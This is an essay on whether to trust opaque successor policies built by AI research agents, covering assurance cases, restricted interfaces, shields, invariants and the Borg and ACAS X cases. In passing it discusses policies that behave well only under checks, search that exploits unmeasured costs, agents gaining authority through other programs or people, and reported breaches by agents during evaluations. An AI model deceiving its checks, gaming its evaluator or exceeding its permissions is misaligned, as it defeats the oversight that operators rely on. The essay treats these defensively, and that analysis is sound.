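# When to trust a decision policy produced by an AI research agent

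## What a successor policy is, and whether trust in it requires an explanation

A decision policy is a rule, a program or a trained network that maps what a system observes to what it does. A household thermostat's policy is to turn on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. A self-driving car uses policies with millions of numerical weights, which a training process sets and nobody reads. For most of the history of automatic control, people wrote policies by hand or designed the training that produced them. AI research agents now do part of that work. These AI systems propose, build and test new policies, models or algorithms with little human direction.

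A successor is a policy that a research agent produces to replace the one in use, which is called the incumbent. An acceptance test is the procedure for deciding whether the successor replaces the incumbent; some papers call it a gate or a certifier. The decision is hard when the successor scores better than the incumbent but no human can fully explain how it works. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a scheduling rule that engineers could read. But a search for better performance can just as easily produce a large network, and whoever runs the acceptance test then has to decide without such an explanation.

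### How much AI development agents already do

The main figures come from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operates fully autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

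Both companies measured their own work and included caveats. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI cautioned that part of its rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether frontier agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain.

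So agents do a good deal of supervised engineering but are much weaker at inventing methods. That weakness matters less here, because building a better controller for a machine usually means applying a known learning algorithm and tuning it over many trials. This is close to the work the companies say they now delegate to agents.

### An invented example: the cooling controller

Imagine a data centre with one large server hall. Every five minutes, a hand-written controller of about 200 lines reads the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the servers' power draw, then sets the fans and chilled-water valves. The operator's one hard requirement is that the room must stay below 32°C.

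The operator asks a research agent for a controller that uses less energy. The agent trains several hundred networks in simulation and delivers the best one, a network with about three million weights. In a 30-day trial in April, it uses 12% less cooling energy than the existing controller, and the room never passes 27°C. The agent also supplies a fluent written explanation of the network's strategy, but nobody can verify that it matches what the network computes. Should the operator switch?

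### What trust means here

To trust a policy, in the sense that matters to this operator, is to rely on it with justification for a stated use, within a stated operating domain, over a stated period. The operating domain is the range of conditions for which someone makes a claim about the policy. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, puts a similar idea in statistical form. A trust "contract" consists of the tasks a model must do, the distribution of data on which it must do them, and a rule that marks the result as success or failure. How far the model deserves trust is then a conditional probability:

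P(the model succeeds on the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

For the cooling network, the contract might be to keep the room below 32°C in every five-minute interval for the next twelve months, given outdoor temperatures up to 35°C, the present servers, and all chillers in working order. It would not cover a 38°C heatwave, or a new row of servers even in mild weather. The contract covers a fixed period because the facts behind it become outdated. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists upkeep over time as one of six conditions for relying responsibly on a system that people only partly understand. The others include a bounded scope with explicit assumptions, inspectable evidence, and a visible record of what remains unknown. If the operator replaces a chiller in month five, someone has to check which parts of the April evidence still apply.

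Trust in this sense differs from confidence, which is a state of mind. The operator may feel sure of the network after thirty days without incident, but that feeling is not evidence of how the network will perform in July.

A policy can also perform well on average and still break a limit that applies to every interval. A year contains 105,120 five-minute intervals. Suppose the network holds the hall at 24°C in all of them except ten in a row, when the hall sits at 40°C. The yearly average rises by about 0.0015°C and the energy bill barely changes, but the hall spends 50 minutes far above its limit. Checking a requirement on every interval therefore takes evidence about the worst interval, which an average can hide.

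Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two kinds of trust with an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend's character, and they trust the postal service because rules and laws constrain it. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that only the second kind suits AI, since personal trust "does not rest on assured technical grounds". Shen similarly argues that benevolence and integrity are the wrong things to look for in a trained model, because it is a function from data to data. The concern that a policy may behave well under test and badly afterwards is still about behaviour rather than intentions, so a contract can state it.

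### The case for requiring an explanation

Many engineers and regulators would say that the operator must refuse the network until someone can explain it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Relying on a policy in a critical use requires good reason to expect acceptable behaviour in every situation it will meet there, including situations nobody has tried.
2. For untried situations, only knowledge of how the policy works can supply that reason.
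3. Nobody has that knowledge of this policy.
4. So nobody is justified in relying on it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the lack of knowledge is part of the case as described. The disputed claim is that trust requires knowledge of the mechanism.

The best support for that claim comes from safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby describe near-complete understanding as the field's central tenet. Engineers must know how a system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure of all this. Their reason is largely that testing alone can't feasibly show that a system is reliable enough. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs another *n* hours without failure is only about even. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one critical failure per billion hours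 of flight, and showing that by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

A record of operation without failure supports a longer prediction when engineers also understand the design. Suppose conventional engineering methods have already made assessors 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults. Then, on the statistical method Bloomfield and Rushby use, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The cooling network's trial lasted 720 hours, which on its own gives roughly even odds of another 30 days without failure. For a controller that engineers understood and had verified, the same record would make about 300 more days likely. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for the longer prediction, because it depends on reasons for confidence in the design that are missing for a trained network.

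A related view is that policies should be readable by people from the start. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) summarise two arguments for it in *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of medical triage. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need inherently interpretable models rather than opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations in health care do not reliably indicate when a model is wrong. On this view, the agent's fluent account of its network is worth little, and the operator should send the agent back to find the best controller that fits on two pages. That is a serious option. If the readable controller saves 10% of energy and the network saves 12%, the operator gives up two percentage points of savings for a much better understanding of the policy. The choice is harder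 when the readable version gives up most of the savings.

### The reply: check the results and limit the use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reject the demand for explanation as a general condition of use. They accept that knowledge of a model's internals is valuable evidence, but they define the fallacy as letting that evidence decide whether a system may be used. How a system works is a separate question from whether a particular use of it has proper limits, monitoring and accountability. An explanation is unnecessary where someone can independently check the outputs, and it is not enough where a deployment lacks a defined scope, monitoring, or a way to withdraw the system.

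It is easy to accept that an explanation is not enough to justify trust. The incumbent cooling controller is 200 readable lines, but it would still be a bad choice for a hall twice the size with no alarm. Konrad and colleagues add that a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial task. Approval therefore has to be for a specific use, whatever is known about the model in general.

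Some of the familiar examples used to argue that explanation is unnecessary are weak. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But the engineers who designed those machines do know, and doctors depend on that knowledge. Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgeons, whom societies license through examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and liability, without a theory of how surgeons think. Dykstra's account of delegation shows a weakness in this comparison. A human colleague can answer questions, face sanctions and say "I don't know", whereas current AI systems express confidence in ways only loosely tied to their reliability. Konrad and colleagues could reply that they are proposing to build such institutions around AI. Until those institutions exist, the comparison with surgeons can guide their design, but it is not evidence that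 an opaque network is ready for use.

Checkable outputs make the stronger case against requiring an explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that when an AI system produces a plan, a schedule or a piece of code, it does not matter how the system arrived at it, provided the result passes verification tools that engineers have built and assured in the conventional way. An independent check of each result then replaces the explanation, so trust does not always require knowledge of the mechanism. They also acknowledge that a design may be too original for the tools to analyse. For example, an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an aeroplane with unequal sides. For strategies in games or in the real world, there may be no reliable tool at all.

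The cooling network falls between these cases. There is no correct answer to compare a single valve setting with, but someone who knows the hall's heat load and the capacity of its chillers can calculate whether a proposed setting could push the room past the 32°C limit before the next decision. They don't need to understand the network's three million weights to do this. They do need accurate figures for the hall, but engineers understand the building far better than they understand the network.

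Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, which still gives the older argument some support. If a policy can behave well only when someone is checking, then passing those checks is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted, and evidence about its mechanism may be the best available.

### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model does not amount to controlling it, citing a gap of 53 percentage points between what a model represents internally and what it outputs. The number comes from Basu and colleagues, who gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. In its written answers, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that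 takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell the hazardous cases from the benign ones. The probe scored 98.2% on a measure called AUROC. The 53-point gap is the difference between that score and the 45.1% of hazards the model flagged.

The two percentages measure different things. An AUROC of 98.2% means that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time, while 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught. A fairer comparison is the proportion of all 400 cases classified correctly, which is about 96% for the probe and, from the study's own counts, 70% (281 of 400) for the model's answers, a gap of 26 points. The study's keyword search also undercounted the hazards the model caught, because it missed some phrasings of urgent advice. With a refined search, the share caught rose to 72.9%, and the gap as the researchers measured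 it fell to about 25 points.

Another reason for caution is that some of what looks like internal knowledge of hazards may be a difference in wording. Of the 144 hazardous cases, 132 came from vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that learned only to tell these two kinds of text apart would be right in 320 of the 400 cases. Probes on the model's earliest layer also reached an AUROC of about 96%, before most of the model's processing.

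Konrad and colleagues also conflate two findings. In their abstract, they describe the 53 points as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but the figure concerns detection. Basu and colleagues tested correction separately, and those results support the argument better. They found 3,695 internal features statistically associated with hazards, but when they forced the top 20 to the levels seen in successful cases, no output changed. Their most successful method, which pushed the model's activations along a chosen direction, corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of 65 correct detections into errors. So on one small model and one task, researchers could find relevant information inside the network but could not reliably fix its errors.

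The study by Basu and colleagues is evidence that understanding is insufficient, but it doesn't address whether understanding is necessary. Konrad and colleagues have to establish that through their argument about checkable outputs. Basu and colleagues also propose running the probe as a separate monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review, which is a use of internal evidence that both sides could accept.

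### Guarding a component, or gathering evidence about it

An operator who proceeds without an explanation needs some other justification. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. In the dependability perspective, engineers treat the AI component as untrusted and surround it with guards, which are simpler components they can understand and verify, so that the safety of the whole system rests on few or no assumptions about the AI. In the trustworthiness perspective, they look for grounds to rely on the component itself, through its training data, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two, and most real systems combine elements of both.

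Guarding works best when the guard can detect what is happening without using AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because recognising pedestrians and road signs generally requires machine learning, and then the guard raises the same doubts as the system it guards. Simple guards also have a drawback. Emergency braking is crude, and a car that brakes for every cardboard box is not very useful. The server hall is more like the aircraft than the car, because a thermometer can measure the quantity that matters. Even so, a guard that ran the chillers at full power every afternoon would soon cancel out the 12%.

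Four kinds of safeguard carry most of the weight when an explanation is missing:

- A restricted interface is a fixed limit on what a policy can observe, output and change.
- An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system reaches, whatever the policy chooses.
- A performance guarantee is a bound, with a stated confidence, on how well a policy does on a defined set of tasks.
- An independent monitor is a system that watches a policy in operation without sharing its likely causes of error, and whose alarm hands control to a fallback, a simpler and well-understood policy.

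A performance guarantee is evidence about the network itself. The others belong mainly to the guarding approach, although a monitor may read both the network's internals and the room's thermometers.

Safety engineers combine such safeguards into a decision by using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three parts. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument links the claims and evidence in steps that lead to one top claim. Each step supports a broader claim with narrower claims or with evidence.

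For the server hall, the top claim might be that the network may run the cooling for twelve months within its operating domain. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that no command the network can issue will take the room past 32°C before the fallback can act, that the energy saving holds in summer as well as in April, and that staff will notice when conditions leave the domain. If the top claim needs all of these, it is no stronger than the weakest of them. An explanation of the network would be evidence for some of the narrower claims but not for others, such as the one about the staff.

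Writing the case out also reveals assumptions about the environment, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort. In the server hall, these assumptions include the accuracy of the thermometers, the condition of the chillers and the highest outdoor temperature of the coming summer. The April trial did not test any of them severely.

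## Restricting what the policy can see and do

A restricted interface requires less knowledge of the policy than the other three safeguards do, because separate software enforces the limits. That software works the same way whatever the cooling network's three million weights compute.

A restricted interface has three parts. Permitted observations are the data that reach the policy. Permitted outputs are the values it may return. Authority is everything the policy can cause other systems to do, through its outputs or by other means, such as writing a file or calling another program. For the cooling network, the operator might permit only the three readings that the incumbent uses. The outputs might be twelve set-points, one for each of six fans and six chilled-water valves, each chosen from 20 levels. The network would have no internet connection and no access to the alarm settings.

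An interface limits each output of the policy. For example, software can enforce the rule "No valve closes below 20%" by comparing one number with a limit. An invariant constrains the states that result from the outputs, such as "The room stays below 32°C." Nobody can check this invariant from the output alone, because the room's temperature depends on the weather, the servers and the chillers as well as the valves.

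### The main forms

The tightest common restriction lets a policy only rank options that other software has already found valid. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) describe infrastructure tasks as choosing the action with the lowest cost among those that are feasible, meaning that they meet the stated correctness, security and service requirements. They note that tests give evidence of feasibility only for the cases they cover. If every option the policy ranks is already feasible, its top choice will be too, and testing only has to assess cost.

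Numerical outputs usually need bounds instead. If the network returns a valve opening of 900%, a simple limiter turns it into 100%. For policies that choose from a fixed menu, engineers often use action masking, which sets the probability of forbidden choices to zero before the policy picks one. A mask can change with circumstances, for example by ruling out a chiller that is under repair, but then it depends on an accurate repair log. (A shield, which replaces a chosen action when that action would break an invariant, belongs with the next safeguard.)

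The principle of least authority applies to everything a policy can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder stated an early version in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program should run with only the privileges it needs for its job. Security researchers later separated permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can get other programs to do. A cooling controller may only need permission to write twelve numbers. Running it under an administrator's account gives it far more permission than that, even if it never uses the excess.

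### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Borg

The best-documented case of a restricted interface around an agent's policy comes from Google, where cluster management software called Borg decides which machine runs which job. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Poor placement wastes capacity, for example when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors. Engineers call these processors stranded because no further job can use them.

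Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how the agent improved one small part of this system. It evolved a function that receives four numbers: the processor capacity and memory that a waiting job requires, and the amounts of each that a candidate machine has free. The function returns one number, a priority score for that machine. With *c* as the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and *m* as the same ratio for memory, the published rule is:

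score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when *c* equals *m*. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would take the same share of the free processors as of the free memory. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free has *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.25, and scores −5.5. The job goes to the first machine, which still has room for another job of the same size. The second would have been left with 48 GB of free memory and no free processors.

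Borg still determines which machines are available and capable of running the job. The function affects only the ranking of those machines, and Borg weighs its score among other objectives. Even if the function ranked them badly, the job would go to a machine that could run it, which is why Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The function also does not receive the job's owner or the machine's identity, so it has no direct way to favour one team's work.

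"Correct" has a narrower meaning here than it may seem to. According to a blog summary of the Borg paper, also titled *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), when the top-scoring machine lacks room for a new task, Borg kills lower-priority tasks there. If the scheduler still works this way, a function that only ranks machines also influences which running tasks Borg kills. A smaller problem with the formula is that a job that requested no processor capacity would make *c* zero and leave the score undefined, so the surrounding code has to define what happens when the function returns no usable number.

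Listing a policy's inputs and outputs also does not, by itself, limit what the policy can do. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that users designate which segments of code the agent may change. That restricts what the agent edits, but not what the edited code can do when it runs. A function that takes four numbers and returns one could also open a file, unless the process running it lacks permission. The Borg rule plainly contains no code that does this. An opaque network can be easier to confine than ordinary code, because a file of weights only specifies arithmetic. The operator still has to check that the file contains only weights, since some model formats can carry executable code.

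### How Google tested the rule, and what it gained

Google scored candidate rules in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. It then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not used. The rule beat the one already in production, and Google deployed it across the whole fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded resources equal to 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources.

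The live measurements make this stronger evidence than a simulator score, which can mislead. But the figure is Google's own, and the paper gives only an average. It doesn't give a range or explain how Google estimated what would have happened under the old rule.

Google said it chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a trained network, because AlphaEvolve performed better and its readable code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google didn't have to give up performance for readability, so its choice offers little guidance for cases where the opaque policy performs better. The restricted interface would have kept jobs off incapable machines even if a network had produced the scores. Readable code has a separate benefit, which is that an engineer can find out why a particular machine scored badly.

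Two other results in the same paper show that a narrow interface can reduce the amount of checking needed. AlphaEvolve improved the rule for dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks, which made the operation 23% faster on average. The agent could change only how the multiplication was divided, so the correctness of the result did not depend on the new rule. In another task, AlphaEvolve directly edited the low-level code of an attention computation and made it 32% faster. These edits could change the answer, so Google checked each proposed edit against the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

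Little public information about the Borg rule dates from 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeated the 0.7% figure that December. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, refers to algorithms deployed across critical parts of Google's infrastructure but does not name the scheduling rule. The July account by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius lists chip design, database and compiler improvements but does not mention the rule either. Neither 2026 account reports that Google withdrew the rule or gives a newer measurement. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* adds that all the performance figures in the July announcement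 come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

### When permitted outputs add up to harm

The Borg function places one job at a time, and most bad placements only reduce efficiency. But a controller acts on the same machinery all year, so a series of permitted outputs can cause damage that no single output would cause.

Suppose the manufacturer rates each chiller compressor in the server hall for 100,000 starts. Under the incumbent, a compressor starts about 12 times a day and would reach that number in 23 years. The network, however, has learned to save energy by closing and opening the valves in alternate five-minute intervals. Each time the valves close, the chillers have no load and the compressors stop. They now start 144 times a day and would reach 100,000 starts in under two years, even though every set-point is within its bounds and the room stays cool. The April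 trial would have used up about 4% of the compressors' rated life without affecting the energy figure or the temperature record.

If the research agent's score counted only energy and temperature, nothing steered its search away from this pattern. InfoQ warns more generally that evolutionary search will exploit anything the evaluator does not measure.

Letting each set-point move by only one level per interval works badly. If the compressors cut out between the two lowest valve levels, the network could still restart them repeatedly by alternating between those levels. Going from the lowest level to the highest would also take 19 intervals, or 95 minutes, which could be too slow when the servers suddenly get busy. A better rule is to keep the valves open for at least two hours once they open. This limits the compressors to fewer than 12 starts a day and never delays cooling, although it wastes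 some energy. But the operator can write this rule only after realising that compressor starts matter, and bounds on single outputs will not reveal the next problem of this kind.

Even a narrow interface can allow too many outputs to check in advance. Twelve set-points with 20 levels each give 20¹² combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A simulator testing a million combinations a second would need about 130 years to try them all for a single set of sensor readings.

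Knowledge of the building can make most of these checks unnecessary. If more airflow and more chilled water always cool the hall, then the hottest case is the one with all twelve set-points at their lowest, and a calculation for that case covers all the others. This shortcut fails when outputs interact, as when two fans blow against each other and may cool a row of servers less than either would alone.

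The operator could instead replace the free set-points with a menu of 40 cooling modes, few enough for engineers to check one by one. But the policy makes twelve decisions an hour, so there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ possible hourly sequences of modes, too many to check this way. To rule out harm from sequences, engineers need an argument about the states that the hall can reach.

### Authority through other programs and people

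A policy can have more authority than its list of permitted outputs suggests. For example, the building-management software might move computing work to another site whenever the cooling runs at maximum for an hour. The network could then cause a move by holding twelve permitted set-points at their highest level, even though it has no permission to move work itself.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a classic example of borrowed permission in computer security. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing records. A user without access to that directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records, although both it and the user stayed within their own permissions.

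AI agents that call other agents create many such opportunities. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, warn that delegation can widen authority when the second agent has different tools or looser rules. They propose carrying restrictions down the chain of calls. The second agent may use only the tools that both agents have permission to use, its budget can only shrink, and any requirement for human approval still applies. They also treat security as a property of the whole path of actions, so an unauthorised step is a violation even if the final answer is correct. These rules govern calls between agents, so they would cover the building-management software only if engineers had recognised its reaction to the set-points as part of the chain.

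A policy can also gain authority through the people who act on its advice. A cautious operator might at first let the network only recommend changes, with a technician approving each one. On an eight-hour shift, the technician would receive 96 recommendations of twelve set-points each. After several weeks of sensible advice, the technician would be unlikely to think carefully about every one. The network's authority would then be close to the technician's own, which may include silencing alarms and overriding the bounds on the valves. The research agent's written explanation can also influence decisions through the people who read it, even though the agent has no connection to the building.

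All these limits depend on enforcement that works. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems that their developers had meant to isolate them from. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. These were general-purpose agents in cybersecurity tests, so the incidents are a more direct warning about the research agent than about a network that can only return twelve numbers.

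### What restriction costs

Tight limits also block useful actions. Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated its policies, with a task-completion rate of 86.9%. They measured both figures on their own system and against their own rules, so the results illustrate the trade-off but may not predict it for other systems.

A narrow interface also makes some improvements impossible to find. Borg's scoring function was easy to separate from the rest of the scheduler, but this is harder with consensus protocols, which let computers in different places agree on a common order of commands even when some of them fail. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing AI frameworks for improving self-contained policies such as schedulers are a poor fit for these protocols, because a protocol's logic is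 spread over many communicating machines.

Burgelin and colleagues therefore gave an agent much more freedom, along with a library of known techniques, a modular code skeleton and tools for formal proof. The resulting protocol reduced average delay by 12.2% on write-heavy work and by 33.3% on read-heavy work, compared with the fastest existing alternative for each. In a preliminary experiment without the library, skeleton and proof tools, several of the agent's candidate protocols stopped serving users even though a majority of the machines still worked. Testing covers only some of the orders in which messages can arrive and machines can fail, so the researchers required machine-checked proofs that a protocol, as modelled, is safe in every possible execution.

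## Properties that must hold whatever the policy chooses

Engineers can cover every possible sequence of outputs at once by asking which states the hall can reach, whatever the policy does. An invariant makes that question precise. Formally, it is a set of states S that meets two conditions:

1. The system starts in S.
2. Every permitted step from a state in S ends in S.

A step includes the policy's choice and whatever the surroundings do before the next choice, such as a sudden rise in the servers' heat. If both conditions hold, the system never leaves S. It starts in S, so its first step ends in S, so its second step starts in S, and so on. A single proof of condition 2 therefore covers all 105,120 five-minute intervals in a year.

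S must contain only states that meet the operator's requirement and from which a violation can still be prevented. A room at 31.9°C is below the 32°C limit, but if it is warming quickly, it will pass the limit within a minute whatever anyone does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car's safe states exclude every position and speed from which braking would no longer stop it before the edge.

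Rules about timing can also become invariants if the recorded state includes a timer. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, which can't be checked from the valve's position alone. The two-hour valve rule that protects the cooling compressors fits the definition in the same way.

### Proving the policy safe, or enforcing safety from outside

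One way to secure an invariant is to prove that the policy preserves S. The proof must show that, from every state in S, the policy's action can lead only to states in S. For a 200-line controller, an engineer can check each branch of the code. For a neural network, software divides the possible inputs into small cells and calculates which outputs the network could give within each cell. A model of the surroundings then gives the possible next states. The result applies only to that network, so someone has to repeat the check if the research agent retrains it.

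The alternative is to enforce S from outside with a shield, which replaces any action leading out of S. Unlike a fallback, a shield can correct one command and leave the policy in charge of the next. Alshiekh and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.
2. They write a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. The model has to be conservative, which means that it allows everything the real surroundings can do, and possibly more.
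3. An algorithm treats the rule and the model as a game. The surroundings move, then the system moves, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state.
4. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid losing for ever, however the surroundings play. These states form S.
5. In operation, the shield permits any action that keeps the system in S.

An algorithm can carry out step 4 by deleting the unsafe states, then repeatedly deleting every state from which the environment could force the system into a deleted one, until no more states qualify. If the starting state is deleted, no shield can guarantee the rule.

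A shield can run before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or run after the policy and correct unsafe choices. The list works like the action masks described earlier, except that it comes from a calculation about future states. Correcting choices is simpler for a finished network such as the cooling controller, because the network needs no changes.

The effort of building a shield depends on the safety rule and the simplified model, not on the size of the network. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so the operator could keep the same shield for later policies as long as the hall and its limit stay the same. By contrast, *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that engineers who build formal rules into a policy during training must retrain the policy whenever the rules, the environment or the rewards change.

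But a shield does not guarantee good performance. If the network constantly proposes unsafe settings, the shield's corrections will control the hall, and the 12% saving measured in April will be a poor guide to the energy bill.

### The 30°C calculation

Suppose the server hall has a backup cooling system that can cool the room under any heat load, but takes 4 minutes to start. Engineers calculate that the room warms by at most 0.5°C a minute, even with every fan and valve at its lowest setting. The room can then warm by 2°C while the backup starts, so the latest safe starting temperature is:

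32 − (0.5 × 4) = 30°C

The shield lets the network control the room up to 30°C and then starts the backup, whatever the network requests. S contains the states in which the room is at or below 30°C with the backup off. It also contains the states in which the backup has been starting for *t* minutes and the room is at or below 30 + 0.5*t*. No permitted step leads out of this set. After four minutes the room is at 32°C at most, and the backup begins to cool it. (Because the operator wants the room to stay below 32°C, a real shield would start the backup slightly earlier.)

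This calculation does not involve the network, so the result would hold even for a network trained to overheat the room, as long as it could not disable the backup or interfere with the thermometer.

The result assumes that the shield reads the thermometer continuously. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, discuss the same problem for a car that has to stop before an obstacle. Safety is easier to prove for a system that reacts instantly, but real software runs on a clock and has to act earlier to allow for the gap between readings. If the shield read the temperature only every five minutes, as the network does, the room could warm for five minutes before the shield detected the change and four more while the backup started. The starting temperature would then have to be 32 − (0.5 × 9) = 27.5°C.

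Now suppose the room actually warms by 0.8°C a minute, perhaps because the operator has added a row of servers. With continuous readings and a start at 30°C, it reaches 30 + (0.8 × 4) = 33.2°C. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is now false, so it no longer applies to this room.

The operator could assume a higher rate to be safe. At 0.8°C a minute, the backup has to start at 28.8°C with continuous readings, or at 24.8°C with readings every five minutes. At 24.8°C it might run on many ordinary afternoons and use up the energy that the network saves. But assuming too low a rate makes the shield unsafe, so the operator has to know the true maximum fairly accurately.

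### ACAS X, a policy in a table

Aviation has the best-documented case of this method applied to a policy that nobody wrote by hand. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of imminent mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to succeed TCAS, which large passenger aircraft have carried for decades. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns.

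Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how its designers produced the policy. They wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, with or without advice. They attached a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, which means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each piece of advice carried a small penalty, because unnecessary alerts disrupt pilots. An algorithm then calculated a score for every possible piece of advice in every situation. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for this kind of calculation:

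Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advice *a* in situation *s*, and R is the immediate reward, which is negative for collisions and alerts. T is the probability that situation s′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next situations, and "max" takes the score of the best advice available in each. The factor γ gives future rewards slightly less weight. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In flight, the computer looks up the entries closest to the current situation, interpolates between them and gives the advice with the highest score.

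The version that Jeannin and colleagues examined covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, angle, height and previous advice. As with the cooling network, engineers understand how the algorithm produced the scores, but no one can read through the result to confirm that each piece of advice is safe.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a safe region for each piece of advice before turning to the table. A safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice will prevent a near collision. They proved these regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers any system that gives each piece of advice only inside its safe region, however the system chooses among the safe options. Finally, they checked the table's advice against the regions at all 648.6 billion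 points.

The proof rests on assumptions about the aircraft and the pilot:

- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
- The pilot begins to follow ordinary advice within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, the limits are 3 seconds and a third of gravity.
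- The pilot keeps following the advice until new advice arrives.

No system could guarantee safety from every starting point. When two aircraft are already too close and flying head-on, no manoeuvre will separate them in time.

### What the comparison with the real table found

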